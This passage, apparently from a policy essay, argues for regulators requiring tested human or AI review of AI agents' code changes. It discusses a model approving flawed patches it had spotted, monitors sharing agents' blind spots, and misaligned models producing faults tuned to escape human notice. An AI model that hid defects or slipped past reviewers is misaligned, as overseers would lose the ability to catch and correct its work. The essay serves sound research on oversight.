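A regulator could follow the nuclear model for routine tests and let a developer's own employees run them, as long as they did not work on the design. This would require fewer outside specialists. The case for outside testers is stronger for a first test or one that follows a serious incident.

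The objection with the most evidence behind it is that AI will replace the human reviewers. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that had reviewed over 535,000 code changes and approved and merged over 331,000. The changes it reviewed caused one-fiftieth as many serious incidents as other changes, and engineers reversed them a third as often. The system accepts only changes that look low-risk, so they would have caused less trouble whoever reviewed them. Even so, a law that required a person to read every change would waste a lot of time on routine edits.

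AI reviewers also make mistakes. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), one of Anthropic's smaller models, Haiku, approved 28 wrong patches at its high effort setting, including 16 in which it had identified the defect. It may have treated those defects as outside the task, but the wrong patches would still have gone through. Newman and colleagues found that developers who used AI for reviews were no less likely to have trouble keeping up with the volume of changes. Pistillo and colleagues warn that a monitor may share the blind spots of the agents it watches.

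The requirement should therefore let the developer choose who or what does the reviewing, but make the developer prove that the arrangement works. If people still do part of the reviewing, the developer should test them on that part. Meta's system sends riskier changes to people, so the test would focus on those changes. Bodkin and colleagues would go further and require human understanding until there is strong evidence that AI review is adequate. Their position makes sense for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as starting a large training run, but Anthropic's results make it hard to defend for individual commands.

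Pistillo and colleagues report that developers expect that between 2027 and 2028, AI agents will be able to develop their own successors without human involvement. If that happens, little human work may be left to test, and the human factors questions will shift to the people who decide to hand over control and to anyone who is supposed to take it back. Testing whether managers reject flawed proposals from agents, as Pistillo and colleagues propose, would then matter more than testing whether engineers spot bugs.

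**A good interface does not make a misaligned model safe.** No human factors test can show what a model is trying to do. Misalignment also exposes a flaw in tests that use planted faults. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human approval pushes AI to produce work that looks right to people, so the remaining errors will resemble those people do not notice. A team that catches 70 percent of the bugs an engineer planted may catch far fewer of those a model has, in effect, learned to hide. Testers could ask another model to write faults that are meant to escape notice. This would make the test harder and more realistic, but nobody could be sure that the faults matched the real ones.

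The same point is a reason to require the test. Developers describe human review as one of their safeguards, but without a measured catch rate neither they nor a regulator can tell how much it adds. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) argues that a person in the loop guarantees nothing and that "the loop has to be engineered". A low score would show that a developer cannot count on its reviewers to contain a model whose aims are uncertain, and a high score would be an upper limit on how much they help. A company might treat a pass as permission to give its agents more freedom than the evidence about the agents themselves supports. A regulator could guard against that by refusing to accept reviewers' scores as evidence that the agents are aligned.
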